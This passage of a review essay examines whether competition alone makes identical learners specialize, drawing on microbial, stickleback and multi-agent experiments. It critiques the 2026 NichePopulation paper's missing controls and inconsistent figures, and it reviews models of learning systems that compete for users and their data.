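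This result separates the effects of competition for room from those of competition for resources. At every inflow rate, each newborn replaced a randomly chosen organism, so the organisms always competed for room. As the inflow rose, only the competition for resources weakened, and the variety disappeared along with it. Competition for room favored the same skill, fast copying, in every organism.

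The species were also less specialized than one might expect. In one community of six, the species divided the resources, each being the largest consumer of at least one, but most were partial generalists. Only one relied on a single resource, while the broadest used five and was the largest consumer of two.

### A virus that became a generalist

In *Competition and the origins of novelty*, Bono, Gensel and colleagues (2012) found that competition can favor generalists. They grew the virus φ6, which infects bacteria, in equal mixtures of its usual host and a new host that it couldn't yet infect. A single mutation was enough to let it infect both. Each round began with one virus for every ten bacteria under strong competition, and one for every thousand under weak competition. Each lineage went through 20 six-hour rounds, and the team repeated the experiment with three different new hosts.

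Viruses that could infect both hosts appeared earlier and more often under strong competition. Under weak competition, they evolved on only one of the three new hosts, and much later. Varying the size of the virus population from 100,000 to 10 million at each transfer made no detectable difference, so a shortage of mutations didn't hold back the weakly competing viruses.

Competition therefore pushed the virus into an empty niche, as the niche-choice game would suggest, but the virus also kept its old one. Bono and colleagues tested the lineages in which specialists had survived all 20 rounds. The generalists did better when rare, but they usually outgrew the specialists even when common. The team expected the generalists to eventually eliminate the specialists in all but one lineage.

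The trade-off that would have favored specialists was mostly absent. Generalists grew much worse than specialists on the usual host in only 2 of 13 lineages with one new host and 4 of 14 with another. They also attached to the new host fairly rarely while the usual, better one was available, so they mostly used the new host after the usual one had run out. Bono and colleagues suspected that moving the viruses to fresh bacteria every few hours made this possible, because every round began with plenty of the usual host. A steadier supply might have favored specialists more.

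Another virus, lambda, does split, readily evolving in the laboratory into coexisting specialists that enter bacteria through different receptors on the cell surface. *Competition-driven eco-evolutionary feedback reshapes bacteriophage lambda's fitness landscape and enables speciation* (Doud, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) attributes the split to feedback in which the viruses' growing ability to exploit one resource changes which further mutations are beneficial. Competition can thus produce generalists in one virus and specialists in another, so we can't predict the outcome from competition alone.

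### Competition within and between species

When animals of one species become crowded, their preferred food runs short and they start to eat other things. The population's diet becomes broader, either because each animal eats a wider range of foods or because the animals' diets become more different from one another while each stays as broad as before. Only the second change brings the population closer to a division of labor.

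A food shortage can make animals' diets more alike or more different, depending partly on their preferences. If the animals start with different favorite foods, a shortage makes them turn to one another's favorites, and their diets may become more alike. If they share a favorite but differ in their second choices, a shortage can make their diets diverge.

A 2007 experiment on threespine stickleback, a small fish, showed the second pattern. Stronger competition broadened the population's diet because the fish differed more from one another in what they ate, while individual diets became no broader. The fish are a closer parallel to competing learners than the bacteria are, because they changed their behavior without generations of selection.

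Crowding may also affect which fish do well. Bolnick (2004), in *Can Intraspecific Competition Drive Disruptive Selection?*, moved sticklebacks between paired enclosures in five lakes to make one enclosure in each lake crowded and the other sparse. Disruptive selection, which favors extreme types over those in the middle, was consistently stronger in the crowded enclosures. Unlike the experiment with still and shaken flasks, this one varied competition directly. But Bolnick measured fitness only indirectly, and disruptive selection pushes a population toward specialists without guaranteeing that they will evolve.

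Competition from another species often has the opposite effect. If a different fish already eats the second-choice foods, a hungry stickleback gains little by switching to them, so it keeps to a narrower diet. Removing the other species should let the population's diet expand. *Ecological release from interspecific competition leads to decoupled changes* describes a test of this in a lake in British Columbia. The researchers put 40 sticklebacks in each of 20 enclosures and added trout, sculpin, both or neither. Changes in the breadth of the population's diet didn't match changes in the breadth of individual diets, so researchers can't infer one from the other.

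In bacteria, too, a competitor can drive a population into new niches or keep it out of them, depending on which niches the competitor occupies. In *Niche Occupation Limits Adaptive Radiation in Experimental Microcosms*, Brockhurst, Colegrave and colleagues (2007) found that *P. fluorescens* diversified less when other types already filled the niches. *Co‐Existence Slows Diversification in Experimental Populations of E. coli and P. fluorescens* reports that the presence of a second species had a similar effect. It also cites earlier work in which competition between closely related strains of *P. fluorescens* promoted diversification.

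Even within a species, competition doesn't reliably broaden the range of resources a population uses. Parent, Agashe and Bolnick (2014), in *Intraspecific competition reduces niche width in experimental populations*, found that competition among flour beetles narrowed that range. Jones and Post (2016), in *Does intraspecific competition promote variation?*, pooled existing studies and found, to their surprise, that more competition did not broaden populations' niches on average. This pooled result should carry more weight than any single stickleback experiment. But an average near zero could still hide strong effects in both directions, and Jones and Post also examined whether the direction of the effect depends on how far the animals deplete their food.

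### Simulated agents

In simulations, researchers can start with identical competitors and change one condition at a time. *Neural MMO* (2019) introduced a game world in which many software agents learn to find food and water and can attack one another. Larger populations explored more of the map. Dividing the agents into more separate populations led to more niche formation.

*Neural MMO v1.3* (2020) explains the difference between the two comparisons. Agents explored because competitors gave them a reason to spread out. But agents in the same population shared the weights of one neural network, so whatever one learned, they all learned. Each population had its own weights, and different populations tended to move apart when the map was large and rich enough.

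Competition pushed the populations to separate, but separate learning allowed them to become different. Agents that share a network can still go to different places if they see different things, but none can become permanently better than another at a task. In the forecasting contest, updating only the winner similarly keeps the programs different from each other.

The niches in Neural MMO were also mostly places. An agent that has learned to forage in the north of the map may be just as able to forage in the south, but avoid going there. The result is therefore good evidence that competing populations divide up territory, but weaker evidence that they develop different skills. The experiment compared few populations with many, and agents competed in both cases, so it can't show what the populations would have done without competition.

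In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Wheelwright and colleagues, 2018), a subpopulation of agents grows when its average reward rises. The name comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth followed income. Growth crowds more agents into a successful way of behaving, which puts pressure on them to find another.

Leibo and colleagues compared this method with algorithms based on self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. Their method was better at exploiting a division of labor in environments where specialization could be beneficial. The changing population sizes could help agents find gains from specialization only if the environment made those gains possible. Self-play is also competitive, so the comparison shows the benefit of linking group size to success but doesn't isolate the effect of competition.

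Some evidence also suggests that variety among competitors can be temporary. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) examined games including tic-tac-toe, chess, Go and StarCraft II. It represents all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height is a strategy's strength, and width is the variety of strategies at that strength that beat one another in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The top is wide in the middle and narrow near its upper end, so players of moderate skill can differ greatly in style, while the best players have fewer options.

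If learners approach perfect play, competition may produce many styles during training and then eliminate most of them. An experimenter who stopped training halfway would see more variety than would last. Chess and Go reward only winning, so a player with the best all-round strategy has no reason to keep a different one. But many games from classical game theory don't follow this pattern. In a contest with several separate prizes, such as the niche-choice game, even perfect players can gain by pursuing different prizes.

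## Did the 2026 NichePopulation experiment show that competition alone is enough?

*Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026) makes the most direct claim that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. Li concludes that a bonus for specializing only speeds up the process. The contest among eight cryptocurrency forecasters is one of the paper's six tests of the NichePopulation algorithm. The experiment supports a much weaker claim, that identical learners can become different from one another when only winners learn.

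### One round of the contest

Each learner starts with the same two sets of numbers. The first set describes its beliefs about five methods, which are forecasting rules such as extending the trend. For each method in each of four niches, the learner keeps a probability distribution over how well the method works there, which makes 20 distributions. The second set is its niche affinity, four shares that add up to 1 and start at 0.25 each.

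In each round, the computer picks a niche at random, such as a rising market. Each learner then chooses a method by Thompson sampling, a standard technique. It draws one random number from its belief about each method in rising markets and uses the method with the highest number. If the learner has little evidence about a method, the draws vary widely, so the method sometimes gets chosen. If the method has many successes, its draws are nearly always close to 1. At the start, every belief is flat between 0 and 1, so each of the five methods has a 20% chance of being chosen.

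All eight learners make their forecasts, the one with the best result wins, and only the winner changes. It adds its reward to the success count of the method it used in that niche. It also raises its affinity for the niche by the rule

$$\alpha_r \leftarrow \alpha_r + \eta\,(1-\alpha_r), \qquad \eta = 0.1$$

and rescales its four shares so that they add up to 1 again.

In the first round traced in Li's appendix, two learners happen to pick the long-momentum rule, the best one for rising markets. They score 0.97 and 0.88, and the difference is entirely noise. The winner's average belief in that rule rises from 0.50 to 0.67, while the other learner learns nothing from making the same choice.

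The algorithm applies the bonus before it picks the winner. It multiplies a learner's reward by $1 + \lambda\alpha_r$ if the niche is the one for which that learner has the highest affinity. Setting $\lambda = 0$ turns the bonus off.

Li then applies the Specialization Index, $1 - H(\alpha)/\log R$, to each learner's affinity. For a learner with affinities (0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06), the entropy $H$ is about 0.163 + 0.506 = 0.669. The maximum for four niches is log 4, or 1.386, so the SI is 1 − 0.669/1.386, about 0.52. A learner can therefore have more than four-fifths of its affinity in one niche and still score only about halfway between 0 and 1.

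### The reported results

Li ran eight learners for 500 rounds, with 30 trials per condition, in six domains. The data included daily cryptocurrency and commodity prices, weather in five American cities, hourly sunlight, and taxi trips and air quality in New York. The taxi domain had six niches, and the others had four each.

| Domain | SI without bonus (λ = 0) | SI with bonus (λ = 0.3) | SI with random choice of methods | Gain over one fixed method (λ = 0.3) |
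|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency | 0.314 | 0.786 | 0.132 | 41.6% |
| Commodities | 0.302 | 0.773 | 0.132 | 37.2% |
| Weather | 0.305 | 0.758 | 0.132 | 28.6% |
| Sunlight | 0.256 | 0.764 | 0.132 | 17.6% |
| Taxi traffic | 0.294 | 0.573 | 0.103 | 23.8% |
| Air quality | 0.501 | 0.826 | 0.132 | 9.9% |
| Mean | 0.329 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 26.5% |

Li's argument relies on the first column, where the mean SI without any bonus is 0.329, about two and a half times the score for random choice. Li argues that the bonus only amplifies what competition has already started. But the full algorithm scores 0.62 above random choice, while the version without a bonus scores only 0.20 above it, so by this measure the bonus supplies about two-thirds of the effect. Li also says that the SI exceeds 0.30 in every domain at λ = 0, which isn't true of sunlight or taxi traffic. Excluding air quality, the mean is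 0.294.

Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread, is above 15 in every domain, while researchers usually call 0.8 large. But the comparison population has an SI of only about 0.002, because all eight of its learners must use the same method. Repeated runs of a simulation also vary little, so almost any systematic difference from that population gives a huge d.

Li also compared NichePopulation with three standard algorithms for training several agents at once, QMIX, MAPPO and IQL. Their SI averaged 0.167 in four domains, against 0.756 for NichePopulation with the bonus. Without the bonus, NichePopulation averaged 0.294 in those domains. In weather, QMIX and IQL both scored 0.332, higher than NichePopulation's 0.305 from competition alone.

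### What the bonus rewards

The results at λ = 0.3 can't show what competition does alone, because the bonus rewards learners for having specialized. A learner whose past wins have given it an affinity of 0.82 for rising markets gets about 25% extra reward there. In the appendix's table for cryptocurrency, the long-momentum rule scores 0.90 in rising markets before noise and the short-momentum rule scores 0.80. With the bonus, this specialist scores about 1.00 using the short-momentum rule and beats a rival that chose the better rule but gets no bonus.

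The bonus also creates the only trade-off in the algorithm. A learner's affinities must add up to 1, so each win in rising markets lowers its affinity for the other three market types, and it collects a bonus only in its favorite. By adding the bonus, the designer gave learners a reason to end up in different niches.

### What remains at λ = 0

Without the bonus, affinity affects neither the learners' choice of methods nor the algorithm's choice of winner. It is just a running record of where each learner has won, weighted toward recent rounds. Any real difference between the learners must come from their beliefs about methods.

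Those beliefs can diverge. If a learner's success count for one method in a niche is $a$ and its beliefs about the other four methods are still flat, the chance that it picks that method next time is

$$\frac{a}{a+4}$$

This is 1/5 at the start, when $a = 1$. It rises to 1/3 after one win with a reward near 1 and to 11/15 after ten such wins, while a learner that has never won in that niche still picks each method with probability 1/5. Li is therefore right that an early lucky win with a good rule makes the next win more likely.

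But the learner stores its beliefs separately for each niche, so getting better in rising markets costs it nothing in falling ones. At λ = 0 the experiment amounts to four unconnected contests with the same eight entrants. Suppose luck produces one lasting leader in each. The chance that the four leaders are four different learners is

$$\frac{8\cdot 7\cdot 6\cdot 5}{8^4} \approx 0.41$$

which is the same as drawing four names from a hat and putting each one back. In the remaining 59% of cases, at least one learner leads in two or more markets. Nothing pushes a learner away from a crowded market, because no learner can leave one: the computer draws the niche and all eight have to compete in it. So the version without a bonus has no mechanism for dividing the work beyond chance.

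The leads may not last either. Once a learner almost always picks the best rule for rising markets, it learns very little from further wins there, while a rival can narrow the gap with each win. Each market comes up only about 125 times in 500 rounds, and eight learners share those updates. The leads might shrink in much longer runs at λ = 0, though learners that have settled on different but equally good rules could stay different.

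The experiment doesn't test the claim about limited resources, because every learner has room for all 20 beliefs and can tell which niche it faces.

### Do the learners differ from one another?

The average SI can be high even when all eight learners specialize in the same niche, which creates a problem for Li's third proposition. Li claims that the SI falls to zero as one niche comes to dominate the environment. In the proof, however, every learner's affinity moves entirely to that niche, which gives an SI of 1. Li then concedes that the individual scores are high and switches to an "effective" SI that requires learners to specialize in different niches, but none of the reported scores use that version.

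Air quality, which had the highest score at λ = 0, may be a real case of this. Li attributes the score to especially clear differences in which method suits each niche. Another explanation is that New York's air is probably in the best category most of the time. If so, all eight learners would record most of their wins in that category and look specialized, even if they were equally skilled at everything.

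The biologists' measures of division of labor would settle the question. *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* calculates one index of how strongly individuals keep to a subset of tasks and another of how strongly each task is limited to particular individuals. Li could compute such measures from the affinities the program already records.

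Li's best evidence that the learners differ is that the populations covered, on average, 87% of the five methods. A method counts as covered if at least one learner uses it more than 30% of the time. One learner can use at most three methods that often, so when a population covers four or five, its members can't all be behaving alike.

The learners may not be dividing the work usefully, though. In the appendix's cryptocurrency table, only two of the five methods are ever the best choice: long momentum when prices rise or fall, and betting on a return to the average when they drift sideways or swing. Yet the cryptocurrency populations covered about four of the five methods (79%). If that table describes the test, some learners had settled on methods that are never best. The update rule makes this likely because it adds to a method's success count after a win but never adds to its failure count,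 so a learner that wins a few times with a mediocre method keeps favoring it.

### The missing comparisons

One of two gaps Li lists among the paper's limitations is the lack of an ensemble without competition, in which several learners all update in every round. Only this comparison can separate the effect of competing from the effect of having eight learners that choose methods at random. Learners still compete when the bonus is turned off, and the population that chooses methods at random doesn't use learning to choose them. If all eight learned from every round and their scores stayed near the random level, Li's claim that competition drives the divergence would be much stronger.

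The experiment also lacks a comparison with a single learner that always switches to the best method for the current niche. The reported gain of 26.5% is over a population that must use one method everywhere, so it could come entirely from switching. In the cryptocurrency table, the best fixed method averages 0.625 over the four markets, very close to the 0.626 that Li reports for the population with a single method. A single learner that switched perfectly would average 0.825, a gain of 32% without a population.

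Li reports a score of 0.886 for the specialized population, which is more than perfect switching would score if the four markets were equally common. This may be because the score counts the winner of each round, and the best of eight noisy results includes a good deal of luck. A fair test would compare the population with a single learner that keeps the same separate beliefs for each niche and uses ordinary Thompson sampling, which lowers a belief after a bad result as well as raising it after a good one.

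Li also didn't test softer competition, such as letting the top three learners update, so the experiment doesn't support the introduction's claim that winner-take-all competition is "a structural necessity". Such competition may well matter a great deal, as it did when learners divided a fixed effort among niches.

### The propositions

Li's first proposition, meant to explain why identical learners separate, is that a population with more learners than niches isn't at a Nash equilibrium if two learners have identical affinities. In the proof, a learner moves to a less crowded niche with $k$ occupants and receives $V/(k-1)$. But its arrival raises the number of occupants to $k+1$, so it should receive $V/(k+1)$. With the correct payoff, eight learners in four equal niches are at an equilibrium with two in each, so the proposition is false.

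The proposition would also rule out the partition that the paper presents as its result. With eight specialists in four niches, at least two must share a niche, so the proposition implies that no division among them is stable. The proof also describes a game in which learners choose niches, while in the algorithm they choose only methods.

The second proposition gives a lower bound on the expected SI after $T$ rounds:

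$$\mathbb{E}[SI] \;\geq\; \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)\left(1-e^{-\eta T/R}\right)$$

At λ = 0 the bound is zero, so even if it is correct it can't support the claim about competition alone. At λ = 0.3 with four niches it is about 0.17. The derivation has a deeper problem. It first finds that a learner should put all its affinity on one niche, then introduces a need to explore and arrives at a different optimum,

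$$\alpha^* = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} + \frac{1}{R(1+\lambda)}$$

For λ = 0.3 and four niches, this puts 0.42 of the affinity on the favorite niche and 0.19 on each of the others. That distribution has an SI of about 0.05, well below the bound the proof derives from it. At λ = 0 the formula gives exactly 0.25 per niche, so the theory predicts no specialization in the condition Li relies on most.

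Li also uses this proposition to explain why taxi traffic, with six niches, had the lowest SI under the bonus. But the factor $1 - 1/R$ is 0.83 for six niches and 0.75 for four, so the bound is higher for traffic, and its low score does not confirm the theory.

### Figures that don't agree

Some of the numbers also conflict. A table in the appendix lists a rising-market specialist with affinities (0.82, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06) and an SI of 0.71, but elsewhere in the appendix the SI for the same affinities is given as 0.518. By the paper's formula, the final scores of the other three learners in that table are too high by 0.17 or 0.18. The SI after the first win should be about 0.013, not 0.041.

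The main results also differ between tables. With the bonus at 0.3, the SI for taxi traffic is 0.573 in one table and 0.68 in another, and the SI for sunlight is 0.764, 0.788 and 0.82 in three different tables. The two traffic values differ by about twice the standard deviation Li reports for single trials, which is far more than chance would explain for averages over 30 trials.

QMIX and IQL have identical scores to three decimals in all four domains (0.175, 0.024, 0.332 and 0.138). Separate runs would be very unlikely to match like this, because QMIX trains agents jointly, through a network that combines their estimates, while IQL trains each one separately. The score for random choice is equally suspicious, because it is 0.132 in all five domains with four niches, even though their data and niche frequencies must differ.

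The paper contains two versions of the algorithm. In the main text the bonus multiplies the reward, but in the appendix it is an added amount, $\lambda(\alpha_r - 1/R)$, which becomes a penalty in niches where the learner's affinity is below average. The rules for updating affinity also differ. A first win raises the affinity from 0.25 to 0.302 under the main text's rule and to 0.333 under the appendix's rule, which also subtracts a fixed amount from the learner's affinity for every other niche.

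That second difference could affect the result at λ = 0. Suppose a learner has an affinity of 0.40 for rising markets and 0.20 for each of the others, and wins equally often in all four. After its next win, its affinity for rising markets will average 0.386 under the main text's rule, which is closer to an even spread. Under the appendix's rule the average stays at 0.400, so affinity can drift toward one niche by chance, and a learner that is equally good at everything could then end up with a high SI. An SI of 0.329 therefore means little unless the random score it is compared with came from the same program, using the same rule.

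It is also unclear how much the real data contributed. Li describes the tests as validation on real-world data, but in the appendix's cryptocurrency round, a learner's reward is a round number from a fixed table, such as 0.90 or 0.35, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the reported runs worked this way, the price history could have determined how often each type of market occurred, but the learners would have been discovering differences between methods that the designer had written into the table.

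### Later experiments with better controls

Two studies from September 2026 include some of the comparisons that Li's design lacks. In *CompEvo* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten agents built on the same language model chose news items and forecast electricity demand, exchange rates, road traffic and the price of Bitcoin. More accurate agents got more weight in the joint forecast. On Bitcoin, the system's typical error was 0.0358, compared with 0.0437 for ten agents that didn't compete and 0.0560 for a single agent.

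This comparison doesn't isolate competition either, because the competing system had 2.2 times as many trainable parameters as the ensemble and its training penalized similarity between agents. When Feng and colleagues removed that penalty, the error on exchange rates rose from 0.0059 to 0.0388, slightly worse than the non-competing ensemble's 0.0358. They report that some differences between agents remained without the penalty. But their main diversity score measures how much each agent's strategy changes from one update to the next, so it could be high even if all ten agents changed in the same way.

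The cleaner experiment is in *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (Davtyan, Acuaviva and colleagues, 2026). Four copies of one image network learned to fill in the hidden 70% of pictures from six sources: aerial photographs, street scenes, two collections of robot recordings, faces and flowers. The networks had no labels showing which source a picture came from. In one version, each network had its own router, a small component that chose another network to train on each picture and learned to choose networks with low error. A network that did well on one kind of picture therefore got more of that kind to train on, much as a NichePopulation learner gets more updates by winning.

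To measure specialization across the population, Davtyan and colleagues found the network with the lowest error on each picture, then calculated how strongly the identity of that network depended on the picture's source. The score is 0 if there is no relation and can reach 1. Unlike on the SI, a population whose members are all alike scores 0 on this measure. The version with separate routers scored 0.93. Three of its four networks each specialized in two of the six sources, and the fourth was almost idle.

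They also had both of the controls that matter, a single network trained on everything and four networks that each trained on a random quarter of the pictures. On a test of how often the networks could place a missing patch, the single network scored 0.653 and the four control networks scored 0.642, with almost no specialization. The four networks with their own routers scored 0.665. Having four networks was therefore no help by itself, and the small gain came from their specializing.

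Breadth reduced performance here, since a single set of weights had to handle every kind of picture. The worst network for a given picture scored 0.546, far below the single generalist. But a shortage of capacity doesn't seem to have driven specialization, because larger networks specialized sooner than small ones in a related version where the networks could also read one another's internal signals.

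However, all the learned routers were under pressure to use the four networks about equally. When Davtyan and colleagues removed this pressure in the version with shared signals, the routers settled on one network within four passes through the data. That network became the best at 90% of the pictures, the specialization score fell to 0.08, and the population did no better than a single generalist. Presumably, practice on one kind of picture also improved the leading network on the others, so its early lead spread to them. A NichePopulation learner can't extend a lead this way, because what it learns about rising markets never changes its forecasts in falling ones.

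## What happens when learning systems compete for users and their data?

In the NichePopulation contest, a program decided which learner could learn from each round, whereas in a market users decide. Someone looking for a restaurant opens Yelp or Tripadvisor, whichever has given them better recommendations before, and leaves a review there. That service retrains on the review and gets a little better at serving people with similar tastes, so more of them come back, while the other service learns nothing about them. This loop can start without either company planning to serve a particular kind of customer.

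### Letting users pick the winner

In *Competing AI*, Ginart, Zhang and colleagues (2021) simulated the loop with identical learning algorithms. Each predictor starts with a small random sample of labeled examples. Users then arrive one at a time. Every predictor makes a prediction for the user, who then picks one predictor. Only that predictor adds the user's data, including the right answer, to its training set.

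A parameter $\alpha$ sets how well users recognize a correct predictor. The chance that a user picks predictor $i$ is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha q_j}}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose one of four predictors is right. The user picks it 25% of the time at $\alpha = 0$, 71% of the time at $\alpha = 2$, and 99.9% of the time at $\alpha = 8$. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the choice is random.

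The users came from three standard datasets: Postures (hand positions in five classes), Adult Income (census records of people in two income classes) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing in ten classes). The predictors were either small neural networks or nearest-neighbor models, which give each new case the label of the most similar stored example. Each predictor started with 3 examples, or 100 for FashionMNIST, and competed for 2,000 to 10,000 users.

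With four predictors and $\alpha = 0$, all four were about equally accurate on every class. The differences grew as $\alpha$ rose to 2 and then to 8. At 8, each neural network on Postures was much more accurate on one hand position, or in one case two, and did badly on the others. On Adult Income, with eight networks, one became relatively better at predicting for men and another for women. Different predictors came to work better for different users, so this was a division of labor as well as individual specialization.

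The runs at $\alpha = 0$ are a control that the NichePopulation experiment lacked. One learner still wins each round, and only the winner learns from it, but winning doesn't depend on predicting correctly. The predictors stayed alike, so giving each learner its own data isn't enough to make them specialize. The learners also have to get different kinds of users.

In a second control, the winner received a randomly drawn user's data instead of the data of the user who had picked it. Each predictor got as much data as it had won, but the data represented the whole population. Compared with this control, real competition made the predictors less accurate on the general population. The loss grew with $\alpha$ for any number of rivals and was largest when that number was intermediate. The total number of users was fixed, so with very many rivals each predictor won too few users for their data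 to move it far from its starting sample.

Ginart and colleagues plot these losses and prove bounds on them. For linear regression with users who always recognize the best predictor, they prove that $k$ rivals can have an average error at least $2k/(k+1)$ times that of a single predictor trained on all users' data. This ratio is 1.33 for two rivals and 1.6 for four, and it approaches 2 as rivals are added. For less well-informed users, the minimum penalty they prove is at most about 0.014%, so that theorem shows little more than that the penalty isn't zero.

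One of their proofs uses a simple case that shows where the specialization comes from. One user in ten is of a rare type that needs a different answer, and each predictor starts with ten random examples. About 35% of the time, a predictor's starting sample contains no rare user, so it never gives the rare answer. If a rival does give it and users always recognize a right answer, every rare user goes to that rival, so the first predictor never gets their data and stays wrong about a tenth of the population forever.

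The nearest-neighbor predictor is narrow only because it never sees the users it would have to learn from. It stores every example it gets, and a single example from those users would have fixed the problem, so neither a capacity limit nor a trade-off is involved. The specialization is one-sided, because the rival serves common and rare users equally well. The market therefore has a generalist and a narrower competitor rather than a division of labor.

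### Are users better off?

Predictors that are worse on average can still be better for users, because each user can choose the one that suits them. Ginart and colleagues measured how well users were served by the accuracy of the predictor each user picked. In one set of runs on the Postures dataset with nearest-neighbor predictors, this accuracy was highest with 16 competing predictors and lower with fewer or more.

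More rivals give users more to choose from but leave each rival with less data. Suppose a single predictor with all the data is right 90% of the time, while a predictor with hardly any data is right 55% of the time. If two predictors split the data, each is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 72% of cases, and exactly one is right in another 25.5%. Users do better than with a single predictor if they pick the right one in at least 70% of those split cases, which makes them about 2.3 times as likely to pick a right predictor as a wrong one. With a huge number of barely trained predictors, users do better than with a single predictor only if they are more than 7.4 times as likely to pick a right one. When users' ability to pick falls between those two figures, an intermediate number of rivals is best. Ginart and colleagues proved that such a range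 of user ability exists under fairly mild conditions.

This model assumes that users have some sign of which prediction is right before they choose. That is a strong assumption for a restaurant recommendation, so Ginart and colleagues also ran a version in which 64 users returned repeatedly over 200,000 rounds and learned from experience which recommender suited them. As before, the recommenders got worse for the general population, and users did worse with too few or too many recommenders.

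If missing data causes the specialization, letting rivals buy data should reduce it. *Competition over data* (Kwon, Ginart and Zou, 2022) tested this with 18 predictors, each of which could buy data from a limited number of users it was unsure about. On Postures, a budget of 400 purchases raised the predictors' average accuracy from 0.405 to 0.464. On Adult Income, the same budget halved a measure of disagreement between them.

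But users often ended up worse off. On a dataset of insurance customers, the accuracy of the predictor that users picked fell from 0.875 to 0.814. When every predictor makes the same mistakes, a user who gets a wrong prediction can't get a better one by switching. Specialization through data feedback can therefore help users even as it reduces each learner's general ability.

### Why an even split doesn't last

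These simulations use small samples, and chance differences in the starting data make the predictors diverge. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022, updated 2024) removes sampling noise and proves which kinds of market can be stable.

Users belong to groups, and each group divides its use among the learners. Let $\beta_i$ be group $i$'s share of the population, $p_{ij}$ the share of its use that goes to learner $j$, and $\theta_j$ that learner's parameters. The group's average loss with that learner, which Dean and colleagues call its risk, is $R_i(\theta_j)$. Groups and learners both update without looking ahead. Groups shift their use toward learners that give them a lower loss, for instance by multiplicative weights. Learners change their parameters to lower the average loss of their current users, for instance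 by gradient descent or by retraining from scratch.

For example, take two groups of equal size and two learners. Each learner has a single number as its parameter. Group A's target is −1, group B's is +1, and the loss is the squared distance from the target. Suppose 60% of group A and 40% of group B use the first learner, and the rest use the second. The best number for the first learner's users is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × (+1) = −0.2, and for the second learner's users it is +0.2. Group A now has a loss of 0.64 with the first learner and 1.44 with the second, so it shifts toward the first, while group B shifts toward the second. If each group multiplies its shares by $e^{-\text{loss}}$ and rescales them, and the learners retrain fully after each shift, the market develops like this:

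| Group A's use (first / second learner) | Learners' positions | Group A's loss (first / second learner) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | −0.20 and +0.20 | 0.64 / 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 77% / 23% | −0.54 and +0.54 | 0.21 / 2.37 | 0.71 |
| 97% / 3% | −0.93 and +0.93 | 0.00 / 3.74 | 0.13 |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | −1.00 and +1.00 | 0.00 / 3.99 | 0.00 |

The last column is the average loss over all users,

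$$R^{\text{total}} = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\, p_{ij}\, R_i(\theta_j)$$

Total risk is both the average of the groups' losses and the average of the learners' losses, weighted by how many users each has. Any update that lowers one of those losses while the other side stays fixed also lowers the total. So total risk never rises, and it reflects everyone's incentives much as Rosenthal's potential does in the niche game.

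Now suppose the learners have fully retrained for whatever split they face. If a share $x$ of group A uses the first learner and the same share of group B uses the second, total risk is $4x(1-x)$, which is 1 at an even split and 0 when the groups have separated completely. At exactly 50/50, both learners are at 0 and both groups have a loss of 1 with either learner, so no user has a reason to switch. But total risk is highest there, so any small disturbance starts a move toward complete separation, at $x = 0$ or $x = 1$.

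The same thing happens with any number of groups. For fixed parameters, total risk is a linear function of the shares. Retraining picks the parameters that minimize this total, and the minimum of many linear functions is concave, meaning it never curves upward. Unless such a function is flat, its low points lie at the corners, where each group uses only one learner. Dean and colleagues call such an allocation "segmented". A mixed allocation can therefore be stable only if the function is flat, which requires every learner a group uses to already be at that group's ideal setting.

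The definition of a segmented market also covers everybody using the same learner, so a segmented market isn't necessarily a division of labor. But in the example, that state is fragile. If both groups use the first learner, it settles at 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If a few members of group B then try the second learner and it retrains on them, it moves to +1, their loss falls to 0, and the rest of the group switches to it.

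A market can be stable even when another arrangement would have lower total risk. Suppose two groups, each 40% of users, have targets 0 and 1, and a third group, the remaining 20%, has target 2.8. The best arrangement for two learners puts one at 0.5 to serve the two large groups and the other at 2.8, for a total risk of 0.2. But the market can also settle with one learner at 0, serving the first group, and the other at 1.6, serving the second and third. No group wants to switch, yet total risk is 0.432, more than twice as high. Dean and colleagues proved that splitting a learner in two makes such a market unstable and lets total risk fall, as long as some of that learner's users aren't ideally served. In a simulation with 50 groups, total risk kept falling as learners were added, but some groups ended up with higher losses than before.

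They also ran the model on California census records, with six racial groups and three learners that predicted commuting times. The groups separated after a nearly even start. The commuting data were real, but the choices between learners were simulated, so the result doesn't show that people sort themselves this way.

### When one learner could serve everybody

The proof assumes that each group's risk is a convex function of the learner's parameters, so a learner that keeps improving reaches the best parameters for its users. The risk isn't convex for large neural networks, so a network could get stuck at parameters that aren't especially good for any group.

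Dean and colleagues also assume that there are no more learners than groups. With a third learner in the two-group example, one learner could sit at −1 and the other two at +1. Group B could then split its use between the two learners at +1 indefinitely, because both are ideal for it.

For the dispute about generality, the most important assumption is that no single setting suits both groups. The example makes this true by giving each learner one number for two targets. Suppose instead that each learner has a separate number for each group and can tell which group a user belongs to. At the 60/40 split, both learners get some users from each group, so after retraining both have −1 for group A and +1 for group B. Every loss is 0, no group has a reason to move, and the market stays at 60/40 with two generalists. This is the flat case, in which mixed allocations can persist. Unlike the content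 producers in the recommender model, these learners find it no harder to serve both groups than to serve one.

But if all of group A starts with the first learner and all of group B with the second, neither learner ever gets data from the other group, so each trains only one of its two numbers. Whether a learner with room for both groups becomes a generalist therefore depends on whether it gets data from both.

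In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) call this the overspecialization trap. They built on Su and Dean's model from *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose* (2024), in which users arrive one at a time and only the chosen learner updates. Narang and colleagues gave each user a fixed favorite learner. The user chooses that favorite with probability $\tau$, regardless of quality, and otherwise chooses the learner with the lowest loss. They proved that when $\tau$ is at least 1/2, in some markets one learner ends up arbitrarily bad for the whole population, even though a model that serves everyone well exists.

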